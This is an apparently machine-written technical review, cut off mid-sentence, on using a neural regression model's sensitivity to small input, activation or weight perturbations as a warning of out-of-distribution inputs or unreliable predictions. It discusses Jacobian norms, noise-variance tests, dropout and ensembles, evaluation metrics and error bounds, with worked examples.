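# Prediction sensitivity to small perturbations as a warning of out-of-distribution inputs in neural regression models

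## What sensitivity is meant to reveal about a trained regression model

Regression is the task of predicting a number from other numbers, such as the energy of a crystal from its composition or the distance to a wall from the pixels of a photograph. A neural network does this with a function f(x; θ), where x is the input and θ is the network's weights, often millions of adjustable numbers. Training adjusts θ step by step to bring the outputs close to the known answers on a set of examples, usually by reducing the average squared difference. The weights then stay fixed, and the network returns a number for any x of the right format, even one unlike anything in the training set. We can't tell from that number alone whether x resembles the training data.

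Sensitivity tests are meant to warn when a trained model's prediction may be unreliable. The tester slightly changes the input, the network's internal signals or its weights, runs the model again and measures how far the prediction moves. The size of that movement is the model's local sensitivity at that input, and a large value counts as a reason to distrust the prediction.

Regression needs a test of this kind more than classification does. A classifier, which sorts inputs into categories, usually ends in a softmax, a step that turns raw scores into one probability per class. A user can see whether the winning class got 0.98 or 0.51. These probabilities are a starting point for judging a prediction, although networks can be confidently wrong far from their training data, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes. A plain regression network has no output distribution to inspect,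 as Mi, Wang and colleagues point out in *Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation for Dense Regression* (2019). It returns a single number, such as 3.7, with no indication of how far off it might be.

One can train a regression network to output a spread along with its prediction. Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, describes the usual design, with one output for the mean, another for the variance, and a loss function that pushes the variance up wherever the squared errors are large. But the variance output has no examples to learn from in regions without data, where a warning matters most. The design also requires retraining the model. Mi and colleagues considered users who cannot do this because they downloaded a finished model and never had the training data. These users can only use a post-hoc method, which works on a finished model without retraining.

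### Out-of-distribution, uncertain, wrong

A sensitivity warning could refer to any of three conditions, which often occur together but can each occur alone. An input is out-of-distribution (OOD) when it comes from a different distribution than the training data. A prediction is uncertain when the available information leaves a wide range of answers open, either because the measurements are noisy or because the training data cover the region around the input too thinly. More data would fix only the second problem. A prediction is wrong when it misses the truth by more than the user can tolerate. *Beyond the Norms* (Altieri, Romanelli and colleagues, 2024) makes this last condition exact by calling a regression model unreliable at x when the probability of an error above a limit ε exceeds a second limit γ.

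Suppose someone hangs weights of 1 to 5 kg on a spring, fits a straight line to the exact extensions and uses it to predict the extension at 6 kg. This input is OOD because no training example lies there. Yet every refit gives the same prediction, which is correct as long as the spring has not begun to yield.

Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2024) found something similar at a larger scale in *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*. They built more than 700 test tasks by removing a whole group of materials from the training set, such as every compound containing one element, and testing on that group. On one large database, a graph neural network predicted formation energies with an R² above 0.95 in 85% of the leave-one-element-out tasks (an R² of 1 is a perfect fit). A much simpler model built from decision trees did so in 68%. Valdenegro-Toro's statement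 that a model never predicts correctly outside its training set is therefore too strong, at least if "outside" means from a group missing from the training data.

These successes occurred because the test materials mostly lay in regions that the training data covered. Most of the models received each element as a list of attributes, such as its electronegativity and its place in the periodic table, so an element missing from the training data could still fall between familiar ones. In the tasks that went badly, most of the test materials lay outside the covered regions, and compounds of hydrogen, fluorine and oxygen were the worst cases. The useful quantity here is extrapolation error, the gap between prediction and truth at an input that the training data do not cover, and an OOD label alone does not imply that this error is large.

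Suppose that a machine, run many times at the same setting, yields 8, 10 and 12 equally often, and that the model predicts 10. The setting is well represented in the training data, and 10 is the correct average, so the prediction matches the true function y(x). The prediction is still uncertain, because the next reading may well be 8 or 12. (Altieri and colleagues measure error against the actual reading, so with ε = 1 and γ = 0.5 they would call the model unreliable here, since two readings in three differ from the prediction by 2.) Detectors that treat uncertainty as a sign of OOD inputs can wrongly flag such a setting. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, make a similar point about classifiers: an ambiguous but ordinary image can get a high uncertainty score, and an OOD image can get a confident wrong label.

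A model can be wrong on an input well within its training distribution, even if retraining barely changes its prediction. For example, the least-squares line fitted to a million noise-free points on the curve y = x² between 0 and 1 is x − 1/6. At x = 0.5, in the middle of the data, it predicts 0.33 where the true value is 0.25, and every refit on a fresh million points gives practically the same line. Neural networks are more flexible than lines, but they too fail on inputs that resemble their training data. For this reason, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that a safety monitor should be judged by the errors it catches, whatever distribution the inputs came from. They add that the boundary of "OOD" is itself unclear. When they brightened a standard set of test photographs by a factor of two, a classifier's accuracy fell from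 93.7% to 80.4%. It is easy to identify which of those photographs the classifier got wrong, but hard to say whether they are OOD. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) apply the same distinction to software that finds the runway for a landing aircraft, and treat OOD detection as at best a rough proxy for model errors.

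### The hypothesis

Sensitivity tests rest on the hypothesis that small perturbations should barely change a prediction where the training data constrained the function well, and that elsewhere the prediction depends on arbitrary details of training and may be brittle. The mathematics of neural networks does not guarantee this.

The best argument for using sensitivity as a warning starts from underdetermination. In *Detecting Extrapolation with Local Ensembles*, Madras, Atwood and D'Amour (2019) call a prediction underdetermined when many different values would be equally consistent with the training data and the model's design. As an example, they train 20 networks with the same architecture on noisy samples of sin 4x, drawn from the intervals −1 to 0 and 1 to 2. The networks all fit the training set about equally well, but their predictions diverge strongly below −1 and above 2. They agree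 much more between 0 and 1, where there are also no data, and Madras and colleagues warn that extrapolation may be harder to detect there.

That experiment compares separately trained networks, but a sensitivity test uses only one. Disagreement between networks at an input doesn't by itself show that one network's prediction there is sensitive to small perturbations, so that link needs a separate argument. On the same sine curve, whose slope reaches 4, even a perfect model's prediction changes by up to 0.04 when the input changes by 0.01 in the middle of the data. A network that happened to go flat beyond x = 2 would be less sensitive there but also less accurate. The steepness of the true function and a lack of data both affect measured sensitivity, and a single number does not separate them.

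Results from image classifiers give the hypothesis mixed support. *Leveraging Perturbation Robustness to Enhance Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) builds a detector on it and reports that small perturbations barely alter the scores of in-distribution images. Those scores shifted more in larger models trained in the same way, which reduced the benefit. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) tested a detector that records how a network's internal representation shifts under perturbation, and reports a negative result on OOD inputs that closely resemble the training data. Perturbation sensitivity could work better or worse in regression models than it did in these studies.

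### Where to apply the change

Input sensitivity tests whether a slightly different measurement would have changed the prediction, with the weights held fixed. Changing the hidden activations, the numbers that one layer of the network passes to the next, tests whether the prediction depends on fine detail in the internal representation. Weight sensitivity tests whether a model with slightly different weights would have made a different prediction for the same input. Of the three, it comes closest to testing for underdetermination, but only if the changed model still fits the training data, which a random change to the weights does not guarantee.

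Input sensitivity and weight sensitivity can disagree about which inputs are unusual. In the model f(x) = 3x, increasing the input by 0.01 increases the output by 0.03, whether x is 1 or 100. Increasing the weight from 3 to 3.01 increases the output by 0.01 at x = 1 and by 1 at x = 100. If the training data lie near zero, weight sensitivity therefore distinguishes the remote input at x = 100, while input sensitivity is the same at both points.

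In practice, the choice of what to perturb often depends on access to the model. Mi and colleagues distinguish a black box, where one can only submit inputs and read outputs, from a gray box, where one can also change the hidden activations, and a white box, where one can change the weights too.

### Early work on output bounds

Researchers first studied perturbed networks for other reasons, including the imprecision of neurons built in hardware. Sirisaengtaksin and Kreinovich (1993) proved that networks of such neurons can still approximate any continuous function. Liang and Dai (1995), in *Error estimation and error bounds for neural networks*, gave a method for estimating the standard error of a network's predictions and derived analytic bounds for a network with perturbed weights and inputs. Townsend and Tarassenko (1997), in *Estimations of error bounds for RBF networks*, argued that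 networks would be more useful if they could estimate the accuracy of their own results, which would give users a confidence index. Their *Estimations of error bounds for neural-network function approximators* (1999) uses perturbation analysis to derive output bounds from input errors and from the imperfections that remain in the weights after training. Such a bound limits how much a disturbance of assumed size can change the output. Treating the same quantity as a sign that the input is unfamiliar requires the additional hypothesis above. Mi et al. (2019) and Madras et al. (2019) both studied post-hoc tests. *TULiP* (2025), a recent method in this line of work, estimates uncertainty for OOD detection by perturbing the weights of a linearized network.

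### Dropout and deep ensembles

Experiments on sensitivity usually compare it with two established ways of estimating uncertainty. One is Monte Carlo dropout, or MC-dropout. Dropout sets a random selection of hidden activations to zero at each training step, so that the network cannot rely too heavily on particular combinations of them. It is normally switched off for prediction. Gal and Ghahramani (2015) showed in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* that training with dropout amounts to approximate Bayesian inference, which uses a distribution over models instead of a single one. MC-dropout therefore leaves dropout on during prediction, runs the same input K times and takes the spread of the K outputs as the uncertainty. This is a way of perturbing the hidden activations, but Mi and colleagues stress that an MC-dropout network was trained with the same perturbation, whereas a post-hoc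 test can apply dropout to a network trained without it.

A deep ensemble consists of several networks, typically five, with the same architecture and training data but different random starting weights. The prediction is the average of their outputs, and the uncertainty is the standard deviation. Outputs of 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0 and 2.0 have a standard deviation of 0.07, while outputs of 1, 4, 2, 6 and 2 have a standard deviation of 2. In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation Using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues (2017) found that deep ensembles gave higher uncertainty on OOD examples. The method requires training each network separately. Agreement between the networks also doesn't prove that the prediction is correct, since networks of the same design can share a mistake. For example, five straight lines fitted to y = x² would agree almost perfectly, even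 though no straight line matches the curve.

### Two ways to grade a score

AUROC measures how well a score detects OOD inputs. It is the probability that a randomly chosen OOD input scores higher than a randomly chosen in-distribution one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. For example, if two OOD inputs score 0.9 and 0.4 and three in-distribution inputs score 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the OOD input scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

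Reported AUROCs vary widely. Li, Lu and colleagues trained a network on pictures of airplanes, cats and trucks, then tried to detect dogs by their distance from the training data in the network's internal features, and got an AUROC of 0.537. Valdenegro-Toro got 0.97 with MC-dropout on an easy task, telling pictures of clothing from the handwritten digits used in training, but the method still gave some of the clothing very low uncertainty. AUROC also averages over all alarm thresholds, so it doesn't determine which one to use.

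Spearman rank correlation measures how well a score such as sensitivity ranks inputs by their error. It is calculated by ranking the inputs once by sensitivity and once by error, then correlating the two sets of ranks. The result is 1 if the two orders are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 if they are unrelated. For example, four inputs with sensitivities 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9 and errors 1, 3, 2 and 8 have sensitivity ranks 1, 2, 3, 4 and error ranks 1, 3, 2, 4, which gives a correlation of 0.8.

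AUROC requires only a label for each input, OOD or not, while Spearman correlation requires the true answers. A score can do well on one measure and badly on the other. For example, a high score for the 6 kg weight on the spring would raise the AUROC, because the input is OOD, but lower the Spearman correlation, because the error there is zero.

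## Measuring the response to small input changes

Input sensitivity has an exact definition when the change is very small. Take a model with d inputs and one output. Its input gradient at x is the list g = (∂f/∂x₁, …, ∂f/∂x_d), in which each entry is the rate at which the prediction changes when one input changes and the others stay fixed. A small change δ to the whole input then moves the prediction by about

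f(x + δ) − f(x) ≈ g·δ = g₁δ₁ + … + g_dδ_d.

If the gradient is g = (3, 4), raising the first input by 0.01 and lowering the second by 0.01 changes the prediction by about 0.03 − 0.04 = −0.01.

Many regression models return several numbers at once, such as a depth for every pixel of a photograph. Each output has its own gradient, and stacking these gradients as rows gives the Jacobian J, a matrix with one row per output and one column per input. The approximation becomes f(x + δ) − f(x) ≈ Jδ. *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization* (Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida, 2019) adds a penalty on the size of J to the training loss to make classifiers less sensitive to small input changes. A post-hoc test measures the size of J without changing how the model is trained.

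### Average and worst directions

Two norms are common measures of the size of the Jacobian J. The Frobenius norm ‖J‖_F is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The spectral norm ‖J‖₂ is the largest factor by which J stretches any input change. If J has the rows (3, 0) and (0, 4), its Frobenius norm is 5 and its spectral norm is 4.

The spectral norm of the Jacobian J measures sensitivity in the worst direction, and the Frobenius norm reflects an average over directions. Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018), in *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*, derive this average by adding independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to each input component. The expected squared change in the output is about σ²‖J‖_F², because the cross terms between components average to zero, leaving the sum of the squared entries of J multiplied by σ².

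The squared ratio of the two norms, ‖J‖_F²/‖J‖₂², is about 1 when the outputs respond to a single input direction and grows as they respond to more directions. Walker, Roddenberry and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data*, average this ratio over a data set and call it the effective rank. In the example above, the ratio is 25/16, or about 1.6.

With one output, the two norms both equal the length of the gradient, ‖g‖. The average and worst-case responses still differ, because a random direction is rarely the worst one. A step of length 1 in direction u changes the prediction by about g·u, which is largest, at ‖g‖, when u points along the gradient. Over random directions, the average of (g·u)² is ‖g‖²/d, because its values along any d perpendicular directions add up to ‖g‖² and no direction is favored. For d = 10,000, the root-mean-square response is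 therefore ‖g‖/100. Even the largest response among a million random directions would typically be only about a twentieth of ‖g‖.

This matters for the local Lipschitz ratio, ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖/‖δ‖, the size of the output change divided by the size of the input change. The largest value of this ratio over all tiny δ is the spectral norm. A ratio computed from one random δ is only a lower bound on that maximum, and usually a very loose one when the input has many dimensions. In *Uncertainty Estimation and Out-of-Distribution Detection for Deep Learning-Based Image Reconstruction*, Bhutto, Zhu and colleagues (2023) compute the ratio from Gaussian noise in an experiment on MRI scans. They use the symbol for the Lipschitz constant, a worst-case quantity, but their number is closer to an average over directions. This makes little difference when ranking inputs to one model, since the factor of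 √d is the same for all of them. It would mislead someone who compared models with different input dimensions or took the ratio as a limit on how far the prediction can move.

### Adding noise and taking the variance

The noise test needs no derivatives. At an input x it goes as follows.

1. Put the inputs on comparable scales, and choose a noise level σ and a number of draws K.
2. Draw K noise vectors ε₁, …, ε_K, each a list of d independent numbers from the normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1.
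3. Run the model on each noisy input x + σε_k and record the output f_k.
4. Compute the mean output m = (f₁ + … + f_K)/K.
5. Compute V = [(f₁ − m)² + … + (f_K − m)²]/(K − 1).

V is a Monte Carlo estimate of the variance of f(x + σε). A model with several outputs gives one V per output, and the tester can average them.

R, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2024), who work on model risk at the bank Wells Fargo, use a similar measure in *Assessing robustness of machine learning models using covariate perturbations*. They take the root mean square of f_k − f(x), the change from the unperturbed prediction. This differs from the standard deviation when noise shifts the average output. A draft amendment to the international guide on measurement uncertainty, JCGM's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2025), gives the main term of that shift for normal inputs as half the sum of each second derivative times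 the variance of its input. For example, if f(x) = x² and x = 0, the noisy outputs are σ²ε², which average σ² although the unperturbed prediction is 0. Their variance is 2σ⁴, while the mean squared change from the unperturbed prediction is 3σ⁴.

R and colleagues also consider measuring each f_k against the true answer. They prefer to compare it with the unperturbed prediction, because distance from the true answer mixes the model's instability with the error it already had. A warning for new inputs could not use the true answer anyway. They also mention using the largest of the K changes as a worst-case measure, but when the model has thousands of inputs, K random draws do not come close to the worst direction.

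### What the variance contains

One can calculate the variance exactly when f is a quadratic function. Let H be the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the slope changes from place to place. Then

f(x + σε) = f(x) + σ g·ε + (σ²/2) εᵀHε.

The first term is constant and has no variance. The second is a weighted sum of independent normal variables and has variance σ²‖g‖². For the third, rotate the coordinate axes until H is diagonal, with entries λ₁, …, λ_d. Rotation does not change the distribution of the noise, so εᵀHε becomes λ₁z₁² + … + λ_dz_d², where the z's are again independent standard normal variables. Each z² has variance 2, so the sum has variance 2(λ₁² + … + λ_d²) = 2‖H‖_F². Multiplying by the square of σ²/2 gives (σ⁴/2)‖H‖_F². The second and third terms are uncorrelated, because their product contains an odd number of noise factors and positive and negative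 values cancel. The result is

Var f(x + σε) = σ²‖g‖² + (σ⁴/2)‖H‖_F².

At small σ the slope dominates, and V/σ² estimates ‖g‖². At large σ the curvature dominates. They contribute equally at σ = √2‖g‖/‖H‖_F, which differs from input to input, so the choice of σ can reverse the ranking of two inputs by variance. Suppose input A has ‖g‖ = 1 and no curvature, and input B has ‖g‖ = 0.5 and ‖H‖_F = 4. The variances are 0.010 for A and 0.0033 for B at σ = 0.1, but 0.25 for A and 0.56 for B at σ = 0.5.

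A tester can check which regime applies by repeating the test at several noise levels and plotting V/σ² against σ². A flat line means that only the model's slope affects V. For a quadratic function, curvature makes the line rise from ‖g‖² at the rate ‖H‖_F²/2.

Real networks are not quadratic. In a smooth network, the third derivatives add another σ⁴ term, which can be negative, so the formula is only a guide once σ is large enough for that term to matter. Many other networks are not smooth. A ReLU network, which sets negative activations to zero, is made of linear pieces joined at kinks. Within one piece H is zero, and the variance is exactly σ²‖g‖² as long as the noise stays inside that piece. Larger noise crosses into pieces with other slopes, which the gradient at the original input does not reflect. For example, the function max(0, x) has zero gradient at x = −0.1, and noise with σ =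 0.01 leaves the output at zero in practically every draw. With σ = 0.5, about 42% of draws cross the kink and change the output.

### How many draws

V is itself random. If the outputs are roughly Gaussian, as they are when the slope dominates, the standard error of V relative to the true variance is √(2/(K − 1)). That is 82% at K = 4, 25% at K = 32 and 14% at K = 100.

These errors are large enough to change the ranking of inputs. At K = 4, the scores of two inputs with the same true variance differ by a factor of more than five in about a fifth of cases. At K = 32, they differ by a factor of more than about 1.6 in the same share of cases. Reusing the same K noise vectors for every input removes some of this error from the comparison, at least where the gradients point in similar directions.

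Where curvature dominates, the outputs can have heavy tails and the error is larger. For f(x) = x² at x = 0, the relative error at K = 100 is about 37% instead of 14%.

Bhutto and colleagues could use a variance over only four noisy runs because their network returns an image of 16,384 pixels, and averaging the variance over many pixels cancels much of the sampling error. If all the pixels varied independently and equally, the relative error at K = 4 would fall from 82% to 82%/√16,384, or 0.6%. Neighboring pixels tend to vary together, so the actual reduction is smaller. For a linear response, the relative error is at most √(2/((K − 1)r)), where r is the effective rank of the Jacobian at that input. With an effective rank of 100, the error at K = 4 would be at most about 8%.

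When the effective rank is 1, all the outputs change together, so pooling them gains nothing. Walker and colleagues prove that, for a class of sparse data sets and under a limit on the model's local slope and offset, the best classifier has a Jacobian with an effective rank of 1 at every training point. A network that reconstructs images can hardly have such a Jacobian, because different pixels have to respond to different parts of the input. A model that predicts a single number has no other outputs to pool, so its user needs a larger K.

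Papers on training sometimes report that a single random draw is enough. Hoffman and colleagues found this with batches of 100 images, and *Nuclear Norm Regularization for Deep Learning* (Scarvelis and Solomon, 2024) reports it for a penalty estimated from noisy model runs. In training, errors in the estimates for different examples average out, but a warning about one input can't rely on averaging across examples.

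### Noise level, units and correlated inputs

Rounding sets a lower limit on σ. Standard 32-bit arithmetic keeps about seven significant digits, so for a prediction near 1,000 it loses changes much smaller than 0.0001. If σ is too large, the perturbed inputs no longer lie near x. R and colleagues add that a useful model should respond to a large change in an important input, and that one whose predictions barely change may be underfit. Their example of a small noise level is 2% of each variable's standard deviation, while Bhutto and colleagues used 5% to 20%. If the measurement error of the inputs is known, σ can be set to match it, and √V then estimates how much that error alone makes the prediction vary. That value of σ may not be the best one for separating familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones.

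The score also depends on the units of the inputs. As the University of Reading's *Introduction to sensitivity coefficients* explains, a sensitivity coefficient converts the unit of an input into the unit of the output. A slope of 2 per metre is a slope of 0.002 per millimetre. Noise with σ = 0.01 has a standard deviation of a centimetre if the column is in metres, but a hundredth of a millimetre if it is in millimetres, so switching from metres to millimetres cuts that column's contribution to the variance by a factor of a million. Another column may then determine which inputs look sensitive, even though the model's predictions are the same.

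The usual remedy is to scale the noise on each feature by that feature's standard deviation, as R and colleagues do. They also describe an adaptive version that adds less noise where the data are dense and more where they are sparse. This version suits their aim of realistic local variation, but it changes the meaning of an OOD score. A model with the same slope everywhere would get higher scores in sparse regions because its inputs received more noise there. That might improve detection, but the improvement would come from the density information used to set the noise.

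Another of their options could seriously impair OOD detection. When noise carries a value outside the variable's observed range, they allow moving it back to the nearest end of the range. If the range comes from the training data and a new input's value for that feature lies far above it, all K noisy copies would get the same value. The feature would then contribute nothing to V, even though such an input most needs a warning.

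Whole-number features also need care. R and colleagues round the noisy value to the nearest integer, so noise smaller than 0.5 has no effect. They had to increase the noise on these features to change their values at all.

Independent noise breaks the correlations between features. Two thermometers on the same wall usually rise and fall together, but independent noise often raises one and lowers the other. If the noise has covariance σ²C, the slope part of the variance becomes σ²gᵀCg instead of σ²‖g‖². For the model f = 10(x₁ − x₂), with both readings scaled to unit variance, independent noise gives an output variance of 200σ², while noise with a correlation of 0.99 gives 2σ².

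Small noise hardly alters the correlations in the data set, so R and colleagues consider it acceptable to ignore correlation when the noise is small. However, the factor of 100 in this example is the same at every σ. *Testing robustness of predictions of trained classifiers against naturally occurring perturbations* (2022) also reports that, for trained classifiers, correlated and uncorrelated noise with the same total variance give different robustness estimates.

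Correlated noise is better for measuring how ordinary variation affects a prediction, but the choice is less clear for detecting OOD inputs. The training data barely constrain the slope along x₁ − x₂, because the two readings rarely differ, and independent noise tests that direction. In the linear example, however, the extra sensitivity is the same at every input, so it cannot distinguish unusual inputs from ordinary ones.

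### Computing costs

A tester can compute the gradient exactly with automatic differentiation, which breaks the model into elementary operations with known derivatives and combines those derivatives by the chain rule. Reverse mode, the standard method for training networks, works backward from an output to all the inputs at once, so one run gives the whole gradient of a single prediction, however many inputs the model has. *Automatic differentiation in ML* (2018) notes that the running time of reverse mode grows with the number of outputs and its memory use with the number of intermediate values.

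Finite differences only require being able to run the model. The tester raises one input by a small step h, divides the change in output by h and repeats this for each input. *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015) explains that a large h gives the average slope over the step instead of the slope at the original input, while a small h magnifies rounding error. The number of runs is a bigger obstacle than either error, because each input needs its own run.

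| Method | Access needed | Work for one output | Work for m outputs | Main error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic differentiation | Model code and weights | One forward and one backward run | m backward runs for the full Jacobian | Rounding |
| Finite differences | Inputs and outputs only | d + 1 runs | d + 1 runs | Step size and rounding |
| Noise sampling | Inputs and outputs only | K runs | K runs | Random, √(2/(K − 1)) for one output |

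With 10,000 inputs, finite differences take 10,001 model runs and a noise test with K = 32 takes 32. For a single-output model with accessible weights, automatic differentiation takes less computation than either and has no sampling error. Noise sampling is still useful for such a model if the tester wants to include curvature and kinks within about σ in each input.

The full Jacobian becomes impractical when a network has many outputs. Scarvelis and Solomon calculate that it would fill nearly 40 terabytes for a network that turns one color image of 1024 × 1024 pixels into another. The Frobenius norm can be estimated without the whole matrix. Hoffman and colleagues draw a random vector v of length 1 in the output space, use one backward run to compute the gradient of v·f(x), and multiply its squared length by the number of outputs. The average over many such vectors approaches ‖J‖_F², and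 the error shrinks as one over the square root of their number. Scarvelis and Solomon estimate the same quantity without backward runs, using the squared change in the output under small Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, divided by σ². Neither method gives the spectral norm, which can be found by alternately multiplying a vector by J and its transpose until its direction settles on the one that J stretches most.

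### A worked example

Let f(x₁, x₂) = x₁² + 4x₂. At the input (1.5, 1), the prediction is 6.25 and the exact gradient is (2x₁, 4) = (3, 4), so ‖g‖ = 5. The only non-zero second derivative is 2, so ‖H‖_F² = 4. With σ = 0.1, the formula gives a variance of 0.01 × 25 + 0.00005 × 4 = 0.2502. The curvature term contributes less than a thousandth of this.

With a finite-difference step of h = 0.1, the model returns 6.56 at (1.6, 1) and 6.65 at (1.5, 1.1). The estimated slopes are 0.31/0.1 = 3.1 and 0.40/0.1 = 4, so the estimated gradient norm is 5.06. A step of 0.01 would give an estimate of 3.01 for the first slope.

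For the noise test with K = 4, suppose that the random draws, already multiplied by σ, are those in the first column below.

| Noise added | Output | Change from 6.25 | Local Lipschitz ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.05, −0.10) | 6.0025 | −0.2475 | 2.21 |
| (−0.12, 0.03) | 6.0244 | −0.2256 | 1.82 |
| (0.08, 0.04) | 6.6564 | 0.4064 | 4.54 |
| (−0.01, −0.06) | 5.9801 | −0.2699 | 4.44 |

The mean output is 6.166 and V is 0.107, less than half the true variance of 0.2502. This gives an estimate of √V/σ = 3.3 for ‖g‖, whose true value is 5. Errors of this size are common when K = 4. The root-mean-square change that R and colleagues use is 0.30, and its true value is 0.50.

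The four Lipschitz ratios average 3.25. More draws would not bring the average to 5, because the ratio's root mean square over random directions in two dimensions is about 5/√2, or 3.5. Only a step along the gradient gives a ratio of 5.

### Noise and error over a whole data set

In *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, Levene and Harris (2026) study the related problem of how much input noise a network tolerates before its overall error grows. They define the noisy-input error as the average of (y − f(x + ε))² over a data set, where y is the recorded answer for the clean input and the noise ε on each numeric feature has a scale of σ times that feature's standard deviation. Because this error varies between sets of noise draws, they use Monte Carlo to estimate its 95th percentile. They then divide this percentile by the noise-free error and plot the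 ratio against σ to get what they call a robustness curve.

They also define the mean squared change in the predictions, the average of (f(x) − f(x + ε))², which can be computed without the true answers. When the noise is small, the average change in each prediction is near zero, so the expected noisy-input error is roughly the noise-free error plus the mean squared change. The mean squared change is about σ² times the average squared gradient in scaled units. The early rise of a robustness curve therefore depends on how steep the network is relative to its noise-free error. A network that follows a steep trend almost perfectly has a tiny noise-free error, so a little noise is enough to double the error.

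Levene and Harris tested one network on each of five data sets, raising σ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. They fitted a Gompertz function, an S-shaped growth curve, to each robustness curve and used the fits to compute an overall robustness index between 0 and 1. The table shows their results with noise on every numeric feature.

| Data set | Task | σ at which the error level doubles | Robustness index |
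|---|---|---|---|
| US cancer deaths by year | Regression | 0.055 | 0.99 |
| Flu vaccination rates | Regression | 0.073 | 0.66 |
| Handwritten digits | Classification | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| Breast cancer | Classification | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Heart disease | Classification | Above 1 | 0.28 |

The index ranks the cancer-death network first, although that network's error doubles at a lower noise level than the error of any of the other four. This happens because Levene and Harris rescale every fitted curve to run from 0 to 1 before comparing them, which discards its height. The fitted ceiling is 242 times the noise-free error for cancer deaths and 2.2 times for heart disease. After rescaling, the cancer-death curve counts as robust because most of its rise occurs at higher noise levels. The doubling point is more informative for deciding how much noise a model can tolerate, and Levene and Harris recommend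 it for the two regression sets.

For cancer deaths, the only input is the calendar year, from 1990 to 2020. Its standard deviation is about nine years, so a noise level of 0.055 is about half a year. Some of the resulting error must come from the real trend in mortality.

The two regression sets have 31 points each, and Levene and Harris measured the error on the training points. They present these experiments as proofs of concept and did not test OOD inputs. Their averages also cover a whole data set, but a warning has to apply to a single prediction. If 99 inputs have a squared change of 0.01 and one has a squared change of 1, the average is about 0.02. The tester has to keep the 100 values separate to find the exceptional input.

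## How input sensitivity relates to prediction error

A noise test measures how far a prediction moves, but the user wants to know how far it is from the truth. A simple inequality connects the two. Let xᵢ be a training input and x a new input. Adding and subtracting f(xᵢ) and y(xᵢ) splits the error at x into three parts:

f(x) − y(x) = [f(x) − f(xᵢ)] + [f(xᵢ) − y(xᵢ)] + [y(xᵢ) − y(x)].

Suppose that between xᵢ and x the model's slope never exceeds L_f and the true function's slope never exceeds L_y. The model then changes by at most L_f‖x − xᵢ‖ between the two inputs, and the true function by at most L_y‖x − xᵢ‖. Adding these limits to the error at the training input gives

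|f(x) − y(x)| ≤ |f(xᵢ) − y(xᵢ)| + (L_f + L_y)‖x − xᵢ‖.

For example, if the model is off by 0.1 at the training input, L_f = 2, L_y = 3 and the new input is 0.5 away, the error at the new input is at most 0.1 + (2 + 3) × 0.5 = 2.6.

Of this total, 1.0 comes from the model's slope and 1.5 from the slope of the true function. Input sensitivity is evidence only about L_f, and a flat model, with L_f = 0, could still be wrong by 1.6 here. The evidence about L_f is also partial, because adding small noise to x measures the slope only near x, while L_f has to hold all the way from xᵢ to x.

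*Data-Efficient System Identification via Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2024) derives a bound of the same form for networks that learn the motion of a physical system, with an extra term for measurement noise. Ataei, Dhiman and Khojasteh (2025), in *Worst-Case Distance-Aware Error Bounds for Neural Networks*, call the version with one constant for both slopes "trivial". They derive bounds that can be tighter for networks built partly from splines (smooth curves made of polynomial pieces), but they still assume the steepness of the true function is known. Training data can only give a lower limit on that steepness. If two exact labels differ by 3 at inputs a distance of 1 apart, L_y must be at least 3, but the function could be steeper anywhere between or beyond the training inputs.

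Anyone who knows L_y and has the training data can limit the prediction error without knowing L_f. *Robustly Reliable Learning for Regression* (2026) bounds the true value at a new input using only the training labels and L_y. If the label at xᵢ is 4, the true value at x lies between 2.5 and 5.5, so a prediction of 4.5 is off by at most 2.0. A second training input with label 5, at a distance of 0.2 from x, puts the true value between 4.4 and 5.6. The true value must lie in both ranges, so it is between 4.4 and 5.5, and the error is at most 1.0. For any single exact label, this method never gives a looser limit than the inequality above, because it uses the model's actual output at x, whereas the inequality uses a limit on that output.

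The model's slope matters more to a user who has the model but not its training data, because that user can't calculate either bound. They have to rely on large slopes occurring with large errors, and whether they do depends on the task and the model.

### Steep predictions that are correct

The bound adds the two slopes because the model and the true function might move in opposite directions. If they move together, the error grows much more slowly. *Fighting Uncertainty with Gradients* (2023) uses a bound in which a single constant, L_e, limits the slope of the error f − y itself:

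|f(x) − y(x)| ≤ |f(xᵢ) − y(xᵢ)| + L_e‖x − xᵢ‖.

Suppose in the example above that the true function rises steadily at a rate of 3 and the model at a rate of 2. Then L_e = 1 and the error is at most 0.6. If the model also rose at a rate of 3, L_e would be 0 and the error would stay at 0.1. The steeper model is more accurate here, even though its sensitivity is higher and the bound based on L_f + L_y rises from 2.6 to 3.1.

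A sensitivity test therefore raises false alarms wherever the true function is steep. Suppose a chemist adds a 0.1-molar base to 50 mL of a 0.1-molar strong acid and trains a model to predict the pH from the volume added. Going from 49.9 to 50.1 mL raises the pH from 4 to 10. The same 0.2 mL step near 25 mL raises it by about 0.005. A model that reproduces this curve perfectly is over a thousand times as sensitive near 50 mL as near 25 mL, even if the chemist took hundreds of readings around 50 mL. The high sensitivity doesn't indicate that the model is extrapolating, though it is useful to know about if the volume might be off by 0.1 mL, since the predicted pH could then be badly wrong.

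Comparing an input's sensitivity with that of nearby training inputs would remove some of these false alarms. The comparison relies on the model's slope following the true slope where data are plentiful. *The Effect of Intrinsic Dataset Properties on Generalization* (2024) gives an argument for this, assuming that the model fits every training point exactly and that new inputs come from the same distribution. If two such inputs are a distance s apart and each lies within r of a training input, the model's outputs at the two inputs differ by at most

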